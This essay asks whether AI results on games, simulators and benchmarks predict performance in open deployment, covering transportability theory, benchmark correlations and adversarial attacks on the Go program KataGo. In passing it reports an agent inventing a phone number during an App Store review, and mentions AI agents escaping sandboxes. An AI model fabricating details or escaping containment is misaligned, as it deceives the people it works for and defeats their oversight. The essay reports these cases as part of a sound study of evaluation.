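# What AI results in games, simulators and benchmarks show about performance in open deployment

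## What is being inferred, and why it is disputed

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly test them in settings that a computer can run and score: board games, video games, simulated roads, and sets of questions with known answers. Companies consult public rankings based on such tests before buying a model, and forecasters use rising scores to estimate how soon machines will do paid work. Both infer from a system's success at a game or test that it will do comparable work in the real world.

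The size of this step depends on the conclusion being drawn. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares two claims about a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. The first is that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and the second is that it has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning. The contest result supports the first claim fairly well, because the problems draw on much of the same technique, but it supports the second poorly, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking. The step from a test to open deployment is often larger still, because the task, the surroundings and the standard of success may all change at once.

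### Tests, simulators and the open world

A benchmark is a standard test that many systems take so that people can compare them. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give it four parts: a problem that states what to predict, a dataset split into a training portion and an evaluation portion, a metric, and a public leaderboard. One of their examples is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, on which current methods name the right digit about 99.87% of the time. That figure is a success rate. For a test of n items,

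success rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n,

where sᵢ is 1 if the grader (the program or person that judges attempts) accepts attempt i, and 0 otherwise.

The success rate estimates how often the system would succeed on new items from the same source. In the standard case, even this estimate requires that the evaluation items be independent of the system, which rules out training on them, that they be drawn independently from a single distribution, and that there be enough of them. A distribution is the pattern of which cases turn up and how often. If deployment produces cases by another pattern, such as digits scrawled on wet parcels, the distribution has changed, and statistical grounds alone no longer justify the estimate. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general point as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports a wider inference I only together with further assumptions A, which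 someone has to defend.

A simulator is a program that imitates the surroundings of a task, computes what follows from each action, and can restart immediately. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says the company looks for problems with a vast space of combinations to search, an objective to maximise or minimise, and either enough data to learn the shape of that space or a simulator to generate more. His account suggests two definitions. A domain is simulable if developers can easily copy its task environment and run the copy as often as they want. The board game Go is an example, because it has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions but a computer can apply its rules with very little computation. A goal is clear if a rule fixed in advance can quickly decide whether it has been met. Sudoku has a clear goal, since the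 grid is correct if every row, column and box contains each digit once.

Open deployment means use among real people, in conditions that the developer neither lists in advance nor controls. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a test named after the engineer Steve Wozniak, in which a robot makes a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. There is no list of the possible kitchens, and part of the goal is unstated, such as not breaking the owner's crockery.

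Many tasks resemble a benchmark in some ways and open deployment in others. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) to build a simple iOS app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The coding needs only a computer, and success is easy to judge because the app either appears in the store or does not. But the agent also had to deal with Apple's forms, a privacy policy and a review that the experimenters did not control. It published the app with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where some credentials were stored. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 paid for development and the rest for repeatedly checking whether the review had finished. The agent also invented a phone number for the review process, which an employer would probably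 have objected to even though the app was published.

Reinforcement learning has brought testing and training closer together. In this method, a system attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever earned more. The reward is verifiable if a program can compute it by checking the result, as with a Sudoku grid. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that some tasks are far easier to verify than to solve, and argues that this matters more now that reinforcement learning works in a general way. A simulator allows many attempts and a clear goal lets a program compute the reward, so the domains that are easiest to test are often also the easiest to train on.

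Benchmark scores can overstate or understate an agent's ability. Kapoor and colleagues argue that once someone has specified a task well enough to benchmark it, a developer can also optimise for it, and a high score may then reflect practice on near-copies of the test. An agent may also fail at work it could otherwise do because it hits a usage limit or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

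### Four conclusions from the same results

The easiest conclusion to support is that a system can do a thing at all, since one well-documented success is enough to establish it. Kapoor and colleagues value experiments like the App Store run for the early warning they give of abilities that may soon be common. They acknowledge, though, that a single success under favourable conditions is weak evidence about the typical attempt.

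How often a system succeeds is a claim about level, and it is easy to underestimate the difference between being able to succeed and usually succeeding. An agent that succeeds in 60% of independent attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success in five tries, but only an 8% chance of succeeding in all five. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) documents a gap of this kind in real agents and finds that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, and barely at all on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. Hassabis similarly complained in early 2026 that models that solved olympiad problems could still make mistakes in elementary mathematics when someone rephrased the question.

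Performance levels also transfer poorly from one test to another. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* notes that new methods often fail to perform as expected on datasets similar to those in the papers that introduced them.

Rankings of models carry over to new datasets better than their scores do. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how the order of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, largely matches their order on the much bigger ImageNet. Researchers then built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet in size but making it as different as possible otherwise. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the order was the same, but the accuracies did not replicate across datasets. A buyer could therefore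 use a benchmark to pick the better of two image classifiers and still be quite wrong about how many errors to expect.

Rankings are less stable on the benchmarks that now compare language models by combining many tasks, where adding a few weak models can reorder the leaders. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) says that a model ahead in coding may fall behind in work that mixes text and images, even though a single capability number predicts most scores well.

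A claim about how fast AI systems improve needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of improvement. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, argues that no such scale exists. A small step in a benchmark score can be a huge leap in capability, or the reverse. Chess-style ratings give the chance of beating an opponent, but that chance does not convert into an amount of ability. Indices that merge many benchmarks take their units from the assumptions of the underlying statistical model. The research group METR uses human working time as its scale, which avoids some of these problems. A steep curve on any of these measures is good evidence that something is improving, but weaker evidence about how much of a job the improvement covers.

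### First steps and purchased skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to the inference long before current systems existed. As *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) recounts, he used Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that the earliest programs had put researchers on a continuum with AI at the far end, so that any improvement counted as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The monkey does get higher, and height is the right thing to measure for a while, but climbing has a limit, and early measurements don't show where it is.

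Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, finds the same pattern in later announcements. People described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3 each as a step towards something general. Mitchell agrees with Dreyfus that the unexpected obstacle was always common sense. Mitchell's explanation is that learning systems pick up shortcuts, statistical associations in the training data that yield right answers for the wrong reasons, and then make unpredictable errors when the situation differs from that data. Benchmark names hide this problem. The name "General Language Understanding Evaluation", for example, encourages headlines saying that machines understand language, although the test covers only a very limited version of that ability.

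The fallacy is an error in reasoning, so identifying it doesn't settle whether a particular first step will lead to further progress. Among Mitchell's own examples, Deep Blue's methods led to little beyond similar board games, while GPT-3 belongs to the line of language models that now write software and prove theorems.

Chollet argues that skill at chess is good evidence of general intelligence in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. A machine's developers can instead build in knowledge of the task or supply unlimited practice data, which Chollet calls "buying" skill. His proof of concept is a lookup table that stores situations together with good actions and matches each new situation to the nearest stored one. Given a dense enough sample of situations, such a table could master any video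 game, because a game can generate training data forever, yet it would have almost no ability to generalise to anything else.

The argument depends on being able to simulate the domain. Outside simulators, nobody can sample the space of situations densely enough. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a deep learning model to learn to drive from recorded examples.

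Chollet's main example is OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. OpenAI publicly described it as a step towards systems that can handle the complexity and uncertainty of the real world. When the company let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days. The system was also limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. These weaknesses appeared in the game itself, before anyone had tried to apply the result elsewhere.

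Chollet grants that task skill is the right measure when people want only the task exactly as specified, as with a chess engine. For everything else, Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills on tasks that neither it nor its developers have seen, and offers a set of abstract puzzles called ARC to do this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that ARC may measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle. Drawing conclusions about other tasks from ARC scores would then require the same sort of inference that ARC was meant to replace.

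### Broad ability and the record of sceptical forecasts

The other side starts from the fact that a lookup table is a poor model of a system that does well on dozens of different tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical order. The correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and not much lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories.

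In two studies, a single weighted sum captures most of the variation in a table of AI benchmark scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the share at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% that researchers usually attribute to general intelligence in people. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) finds 79.4% across twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations. Zhu's result is the most relevant to real-world work, because four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Scores on those four correlate with scores on the academic tests almost as closely as with one another, and they do not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance. On this evidence, a model that does well on exam questions will probably do well on simulated office tasks.

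Benchmark scores correlate partly because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. In a separate three-factor analysis, Zhu found that the leading factor carried 74.5% of the shared variance. Adjusting for release date lowered that by 14.9 points, so most of the common factor remains. A harder problem is that these correlations link tests only to other tests, and Zhu places real economic impact outside the study's scope. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 models, and interprets this both as strong evidence of a general capability and as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

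Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies what I would be the crux for anyone relying on such data.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each. Benchmark tables look much the same in both worlds, but the worlds differ in what a score implies about tasks nobody has trained for, which are common in open deployment. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in its 2025 data, where Anthropic's Claude models were strong at agentic tasks and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Even in the contingent world, progress could stay broad for as long as developers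 kept paying for it.

The other argument on this side is that sceptics have a poor record of judging what AI cannot do. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, was already mocking Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the case again in September 2026, with far more evidence, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. He recalls that twenty years earlier sceptical colleagues would have told him to wake them when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, or when AI solved major mathematical problems. By then both had happened, the second with the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. Aaronson calls it a "shell game" to concede each feat once it has occurred and then name a new one as the real test. Sceptics who set a criterion in 2006 should accept the result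 when AI meets it.

This is a strong reply to anyone who says that systems cannot do a thing, or that progress will soon stop, but it is weaker evidence of how capable systems are now. Aaronson describes the change as "wildly unevenly distributed" and still unloads the dishwasher by hand. Optimists have also been wrong. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and a 2016 forecast of ten million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. A mathematical proof also has a clear goal, so a sceptic can accept every AI proof and still doubt that AI can do the work of a kitchen. The escapes from containment are harder to dismiss, because an agent that leaves its sandbox is acting in conditions that its developer did not prepare.

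<!-- Correction for the editor: the sentence introducing Epoch AI's "Claudiness" piece is garbled. It should read: "Epoch AI's Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness identifies the crux for anyone relying on such data." -->

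## When a result can be carried from one setting to another

Social scientists were making this kind of inference long before AI benchmarks existed. Suppose a job-training programme raises earnings in one city, and officials in another city want to know whether to pay for it. Even with a flawless experiment from the first city, they would be partly guessing, because the second city has different workers, different employers and perhaps different trainers. Researchers have catalogued the ways such a transfer can fail, and since the early 2010s they have also had a mathematical account of when it succeeds.

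### Persons, settings, treatments and outcomes

A finding has external validity to the degree that it holds beyond the study that produced it. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in a standard textbook on experimental design, ask whether a cause still has its effect when the persons, settings, treatments and outcome measures vary. All four can change between a benchmark and a workplace. Customers often write requests less carefully than benchmark authors do. A company's network has permissions and outages that a test environment lacks. The treatment changes when a vendor updates the model or a buyer adds software around it, and the outcome measure changes when success depends on a manager's approval instead of an answer key.

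*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts the textbook's framework to experiments in which some people work with AI and others work without it. Two of the threats it lists, short artificial tasks and participants who know AI unusually well, are familiar from older research. A less familiar threat is that the system under study may change within months, so a sound result for one version may not hold for the next.

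Sampling of test material is another weak point. Cook (2018) observes that experimenters rarely sample at random from a clearly specified population and mostly use what is convenient. Without knowing which population a sample represents, researchers can't generalise the estimate to it. Many benchmarks have this problem. Their developers collect exam questions because they come with answers, but the questions aren't a random sample of the tasks in any job.

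In *Validity*, Collins quotes the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright on an ambiguity in the term "external validity". It may require only that a cause still has its effect in the new setting, or it may require an effect of the same size. If a coding assistant saves programmers four hours a week at one firm and one hour at another, the first firm's result has external validity only in the weaker sense. A buyer who needs the savings to cover the cost of a licence needs the result to hold in the stronger sense.

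Cartwright has also stressed that a cause seldom produces its effect alone, and that the conditions that supported it in the study must also be present in the new setting. For example, a coding agent might correct its own mistakes by running a project's automatic tests. On a project without such tests, the same agent working on the same type of bug would lack the information it relied on. Overall resemblance between two settings is therefore a poor guide to whether a result will carry over, since two software companies may look alike in almost every respect but differ in the one condition the result depended on.

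### Pearl and Bareinboim's method

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the older literature consists mainly of threats to validity and rarely states the assumptions that would justify a transfer. They think this is partly because citing a threat looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They propose a theory of transportability for determining whether an effect measured by experiment in one population can be computed for another where researchers can only observe, and from what data.

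The method starts with a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. Each variable has a mechanism, a function that sets its value from the variables with arrows into it and from unobserved background factors. A simple AI case needs only three variables. X is whether someone gives the task to the AI system, Z is the type of task, and Y is whether the task succeeds. Arrows run from X and Z to Y. In a workplace there is usually also an arrow from Z to X, because staff decide which types of task to hand over.

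The next ingredient is the do-operator. Writing do(x) means that someone sets X to the value x from outside, which deletes the mechanism that normally determines X and leaves all the others alone. P(y | do(x)) is then the probability of success if every task went to the AI system. The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) is the success rate among the tasks that people chose to give it, and this will be higher if they keep the hard ones for themselves. A benchmark estimates the first quantity for its own tasks, since every item goes to the system. A company's usage logs generally yield only the second. (To find the effect of adopting the system, the company would also need the success rate of whoever does the work now.)

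The analyst then adds a node S, with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings, to make a selection diagram. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it assumes that the variable's mechanism is identical in both settings. An analyst who suspects that every mechanism might differ has to mark every variable, and can then conclude nothing about the second setting from the experiment in the first.

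A result can be carried to a new setting if, once all arrows into X are removed from the diagram, X and Z together block every path from S to Y. Then, once the type of task is known and the AI system has been given it, knowing the setting adds nothing to a prediction of success. In the simplest case, the settings differ only in their mix of tasks, so S points only to Z. The only path from S to Y then runs through Z, and holding Z fixed blocks it. An arrow from S to X would do no harm either, because do(x) deletes the mechanism for X, so two offices can have different habits about what they delegate without affecting the calculation.

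When the condition holds, the result follows in two lines. An asterisk marks probabilities in the deployment setting, and the sums run over all task types z:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first line only splits the overall success rate by task type. To get the second line, the analyst replaces the unknown deployment success rate for each type with the benchmark's rate, which the path condition permits. The analyst also replaces P*(z | do(x)) with P*(z), because giving a task to an AI system doesn't change the task's type. The right-hand side can then be calculated from the benchmark's success rates and the mix of tasks in the company's records, without first running the system in deployment.

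Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the formula with a medical trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only relevant difference, the analyst takes the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and weights it by that group's share of New York's population. But suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead, as a stand-in for age, and found that it differs between the cities. If the age distributions match and New Yorkers just acquire the skill at a different age, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it by language proficiency would introduce an error. If the cities do differ in age, the result needs adjusting. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so the analyst has to know how the difference arose to choose the right formula.

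Sorting AI tasks by a convenient label can mislead in the same way. On a benchmark where short prompts leave things out, prompt length might stand in for vagueness, but a team that works from templates may write prompts that are both short and precise. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for people who run field experiments, similarly warns that an effect may vary with a characteristic that doesn't cause the variation.

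Graphs with more variables need longer formulas, and for some graphs no formula exists. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that finds the formula whenever there is one and otherwise correctly reports that there is none. This solves the mathematical part of the problem for a given selection diagram, but the diagram still has to be justified.

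### A worked example

Suppose an AI system succeeds on 90% of well-specified tasks and 40% of vague ones. The benchmark consists mostly of well-specified tasks, but the company that wants to use the system has mostly vague ones.

| Task type | Success rate | Share of benchmark | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well specified | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Vague | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| All tasks | | 80% success | 55% success |

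The benchmark score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. The transport formula uses the same two success rates with different weights, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. The 25-point drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of tasks, because the system's success rate on each type is the same as before.

A change in the mix of tasks can also reverse a ranking. A competing system that succeeds on 80% of well-specified tasks and 60% of vague ones would lose to the first system on the benchmark, 76% to 80%, but beat it in deployment, 66% to 55%. Rankings can stay the same when the dataset changes, as they did from ImageNet to ImageNot, but this isn't guaranteed when competing systems have different strengths.

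The calculation assumes that a vague task in deployment is as hard as a vague task on the benchmark. That could easily be false. A benchmark author may make a task vague by deleting a detail that the grader still has, whereas a real client may not yet have decided what the detail should be. Using finer categories makes the assumption easier to defend but leaves fewer test items in each category. A benchmark of 1,000 items split into 50 equal categories has 20 items in each, and a success rate of 50% on 20 items has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

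### Why scores should come by task category

A buyer who sees only the overall 80% cannot do this calculation. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) builds an economic argument on this point, since each organisation has its own distribution of tasks while a public benchmark has only one. In Gans's model, a system performs worse in deployment than on the benchmark exactly when an organisation uses it most for the tasks it handles worst, as the company in the example does. Another company with 90% well-specified tasks would see 85% success, above the benchmark score. Gans concludes that providers should report performance by task category, so that each organisation can apply its own weights.

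Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, calculates the adjusted score by multiplying each category's score by its share of actual use, estimated from usage logs or similar records, and adding the results. This is the transport formula without the causal graph. One of the paper's examples is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, whose overall accuracy does not show how unevenly a model performs across them. An accountancy firm would want to give most of those subjects a weight near zero.

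The same paper also makes a bolder claim, that benchmarks tend to overstate performance. Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge on unevenly spaced pylons, where long spans are dangerous. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. By analogy, a model's answers are good near known points and bad in the gaps between them, and more tasks fall into wide gaps than into narrow ones. A benchmark with one item per gap therefore understates the average error that users meet. The true average is the benchmark's figure multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gap widths divided by their mean. If the known points are scattered at random, this factor is 2. Training on more data narrows all the gaps but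 leaves the factor unchanged, which would help to explain why models with much better scores still fail in surprising ways.

This second argument requires much stronger assumptions than the reweighting does: that tasks arrive evenly across the whole space, that the benchmark weights every gap equally, and that users cannot tell where the gaps are. Developers have an obvious reason to close the gaps that most customers encounter, and Gans shows that a user who can recognise the unreliable regions gains from the system even where using it without that knowledge would lose money. The case for reporting by category does not depend on these assumptions.

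### When the standard of success differs

So far, success has meant the same thing in both settings. Suppose instead that the benchmark counts a task as done when the result passes an automatic test, while the company counts it as done when a person accepts the work. A different mechanism then produces Y in each setting, so the selection diagram needs an arrow from S directly into Y. Sorting tasks by type cannot block that path, however fine the categories, so the transport formula fails. The 55% is then only an estimate of how often the deployed system would pass the benchmark's test.

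Something can still be said if acceptance requires passing the test. In that case

P*(accepted) = P*(passed) × P*(accepted | passed) = 0.55 × a,

where a is the share of passing results that people accept. Since a can be anything from 0 to 1, the acceptance rate lies somewhere between 0 and 55%. If people accept half of the passing results, it is 27.5%. If they sometimes accept work that fails the test, even the upper limit of 55% disappears. More benchmark items would not narrow the range, because the benchmark contains no information about a. Someone has to measure acceptance, as researchers have done by asking the maintainers of software projects.

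The sample need not be large. If reviewers judged 100 randomly chosen passing results from deployment and accepted 50, the estimated overall acceptance rate would be between about 22% and 33%, taking the 55% pass rate as given. Sampling from the benchmark instead could give a misleading estimate. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of passing results on well-specified tasks and 20% on vague ones. If 90% of the benchmark's passing results come from well-specified tasks, reviewers would accept 74% of them, which multiplied by 0.55 predicts an overall acceptance rate of 41%. In deployment, about half of the passing results come from vague tasks, and the true rate is 27%.

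Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two steps can each be correct and well supported yet lead to a wrong answer when combined. The second study has to start from what the first one concluded, with the same system, population, conditions and outcome, and a shared phrase such as "legal tasks" can hide a mismatch. Reynolds mentions vendors who advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Reynolds accepts the transportability results but points out that they cover only a small part of the inference from a test result to its consequences in use. A company that knows the causal effect of a system on draft quality still has to find out whether its lawyers catch the remaining errors, and what happens if they don't.

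*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) offers a test of whether a benchmark records enough information for a given decision. A benchmark is complete for the decision if cases with the same benchmark evidence always call for the same action, so a single pair that calls for different actions shows that information is missing. In artificial spaces of possible responses, Mansouri and Arai constructed prediction intervals meant to contain the true value about 95% of the time. The intervals did so 94.98% of the time for the response that the benchmark recorded, but 10.07% of the time for a deployment response that it did not record. Because the experimenters designed these spaces, the results show that a near-total failure is possible but provide little evidence of how common one is.

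Instead of measuring every outcome, evaluators can learn how a score that is easy to collect relates to the outcome that is harder to measure, then check whether the relation still holds in each new case. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tries this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and checks whether the prediction error averages zero. A relation learned from one model configuration held for three others, including one with a different prompt. It failed for a configuration instructed to be unhelpful, where the outcome was on average 0.31 lower than predicted. After such a failure, the paper's method is to either relearn the relation or stop reporting absolute scores for that configuration. The outcome was itself a judgment by the language model GPT-5, so the experiment is better evidence about the statistical method than about agreement with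 people. When people do the rating, those who drop out may differ from those who stay, for instance in how well they know English, and this can bias the remaining ratings. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) addresses this problem.

### Bounds instead of single figures

The range from 0 to 55% is an example of partial transportability. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) defines an effect as partially transportable if the data and the selection diagram confine it to a range narrower than 0 to 1. Missing categories also lead to ranges. If a tenth of the company's tasks belonged to a type absent from the benchmark, and the rest had the 55% success rate worked out above, overall success on the benchmark's test could be anywhere from 49.5% to 59.5%.

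*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) develops a way to compute the worst case, which is the largest average error in the new setting under any causal model that fits both the selection diagram and the data from the settings already studied. An example with three classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes, shows why this is useful. The first is wrong in 1% and 4% of cases in two source settings but in 49% of cases in the target, because it relies on a signal that is almost always accurate in the source settings and no better than a coin toss in the target. The second uses only the direct causes of the outcome and is wrong 20% of the time in every setting. The third uses a consequence of the outcome, and its error rates in the same three settings are 3%, 5% and 4%.

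Someone choosing by test results would pick the first classifier, and the second source setting would seem to confirm that choice. Someone following the usual advice to rely on causes would pick the second classifier, which is safe but mediocre. The third classifier is best only under the diagram's assumption that the mechanism linking the outcome to its consequence stays the same in the target setting.

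A range of possible values can be enough to act on. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes asking whether an action would be justified at every value consistent with the evidence. In the worked example, acceptance cannot exceed 55%, so a company that needs 60% of the work to be acceptable can reject the system. A company that needs 20% can't decide yet and should pay for a sample of human judgements.

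All of these methods, including the bounds, depend on a diagram that somebody has to supply, which is sceptics' main objection. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that knowing where two populations differ is more demanding than knowing the causal structure of one. They also list complications that their theory leaves out, including measurement error, small samples and doubt about the graph itself. Bareinboim and Pearl suggest that algorithms might help to infer missing diagrams from data. But data cannot always identify the right diagram. In the language proficiency example, the same data fitted two diagrams that called for different formulas.

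Open deployment makes the difficulty worse because nobody has a full list of its conditions. If an analyst overlooks a difference between the two settings, the diagram will lack an arrow for it, and the method will assume that the settings are the same in that respect. Pearl and Bareinboim argue that people who never draw a diagram make the same assumptions without showing them. That is a good reason to draw one, but the resulting number is still no more trustworthy than the assumptions behind it. The method can also be too cautious. It allows every variable to alter the effect of every other, so an analyst who can defend a simpler relationship may be able to transfer more than the general theory permits.

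### What an agent must have learned

A different objection, from Richens and Everitt (2024) in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, is that transportability theory does not by itself show that a system needs causal knowledge to adapt. The theory works out what follows when all prior assumptions concern causal structure, but deep learning systems can exploit many other regularities, which may be enough to perform well in a new setting. Richens and Everitt set out to prove that causal knowledge is necessary, without assuming it, by asking what an agent must have learned if it keeps performing well as its environment changes.

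They measure performance by regret, the difference between the expected utility of the best possible policy and that of the agent's own:

δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy].

The changes they consider are local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples are fixing every patient's blood pressure at one value and moving every object in an image ten pixels to the left. They also consider random mixtures of such changes.

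The first theorem covers perfect agents. For almost all decision problems that meet its conditions, anyone who knows the best policy under every mixture of local interventions can reconstruct the causal graph of all the variables that affect utility, together with their probabilities. The proof finds the points where the best decision changes. If an optimal doctor would switch treatments once the chance of some side effect passed 30%, that threshold gives an equation for the strength of the causes involved, and enough thresholds determine the whole model. The second theorem covers imperfect agents. If their regret never exceeds a small δ, the reconstructed model is approximately correct, with errors that grow in proportion to δ, though it may miss weak causal links. The third theorem is the converse of this result, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with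 low regret.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so to keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI system with the same ability would need equivalent knowledge.

The theorems have demanding conditions. The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable in the environment, and at least some changes to the environment must alter which decision is best. The agent's decision must also affect utility directly, not by changing the environment. A system that labels X-rays can meet this last condition, but a car that changes the traffic around it cannot, nor can an agent that edits files over many steps. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases,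 since the condition mainly simplifies their proofs. They use "learning a causal model" to mean only that the agent's policies contain the same information as a causal model. The agent need not store that information in any recognisable form.

The theorem infers causal knowledge from success under a vast range of changes, so a good benchmark score in one setting does not imply such knowledge. Chollet's lookup table would do well there too. The theorem also implies that an agent with a badly wrong causal model must do badly under some change, but it does not identify that change or show whether it will occur in deployment. There is some evidence that networks learn models of their surroundings. Richens and Everitt cite a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, which had formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers edited this representation, the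 predicted moves changed to match, even for boards unlike those in training. However, Othello has a small board and rules that never change.

Even an agent with perfect knowledge of its training environment can be unpredictable outside it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical system that has learned exactly how two treatments affect both blood pressure and the outcome in the patients it was trained on. It must then choose a treatment for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit all the observations so far. Under one, the first treatment gives a good outcome for 20% of these new patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the first succeeds for 80% and the second for 40%. An observer who has only watched the system cannot know which model it has learned,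 so they can't rule out its choosing either treatment.

This result assumes that the system always chooses what its own model implies is best, so real systems may be even harder to predict. Bellot and colleagues also derive a condition under which an observer can rule out some of a system's decisions in advance. The condition is generally easier to meet when the new circumstance was common in the training environment. If most of the training patients had shared that blood pressure, their outcomes would have provided much more information about how each treatment works in patients on the second drug.

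## Go programs and opponents who search for weaknesses

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A computer can simulate the game perfectly and score it exactly, and the best programs have been stronger than any person for years. A match differs from training only in the opponent, since the rules, the board and the goal stay the same. Experiments with the program KataGo show that a change of opponent can greatly affect how well a program does.

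### How self-play produces strength

KataGo learns by playing against itself, a method taken from DeepMind's AlphaZero. For each position, its neural network outputs a probability for every possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search procedure uses both outputs to look ahead along promising lines before it picks a move. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search preferred, and its winning estimates towards the actual results. As the network improves, the search improves too and produces better games to learn from.

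KataGo trains by playing against itself, so its opponent always has about the same strength and habits. If both sides misjudge some type of position, neither will steer the game towards it to profit from the other's mistake, so training may never correct the error. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training runs only approximate this, and until 2022 nobody knew how exploitable the strongest Go programs still were.

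### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. It started from random play, faced a frozen copy of KataGo in every game, and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network. This requires a working copy of KataGo but not access to its weights. The attacker would have learned little from losing every game to a strong version of KataGo, so the researchers began with early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

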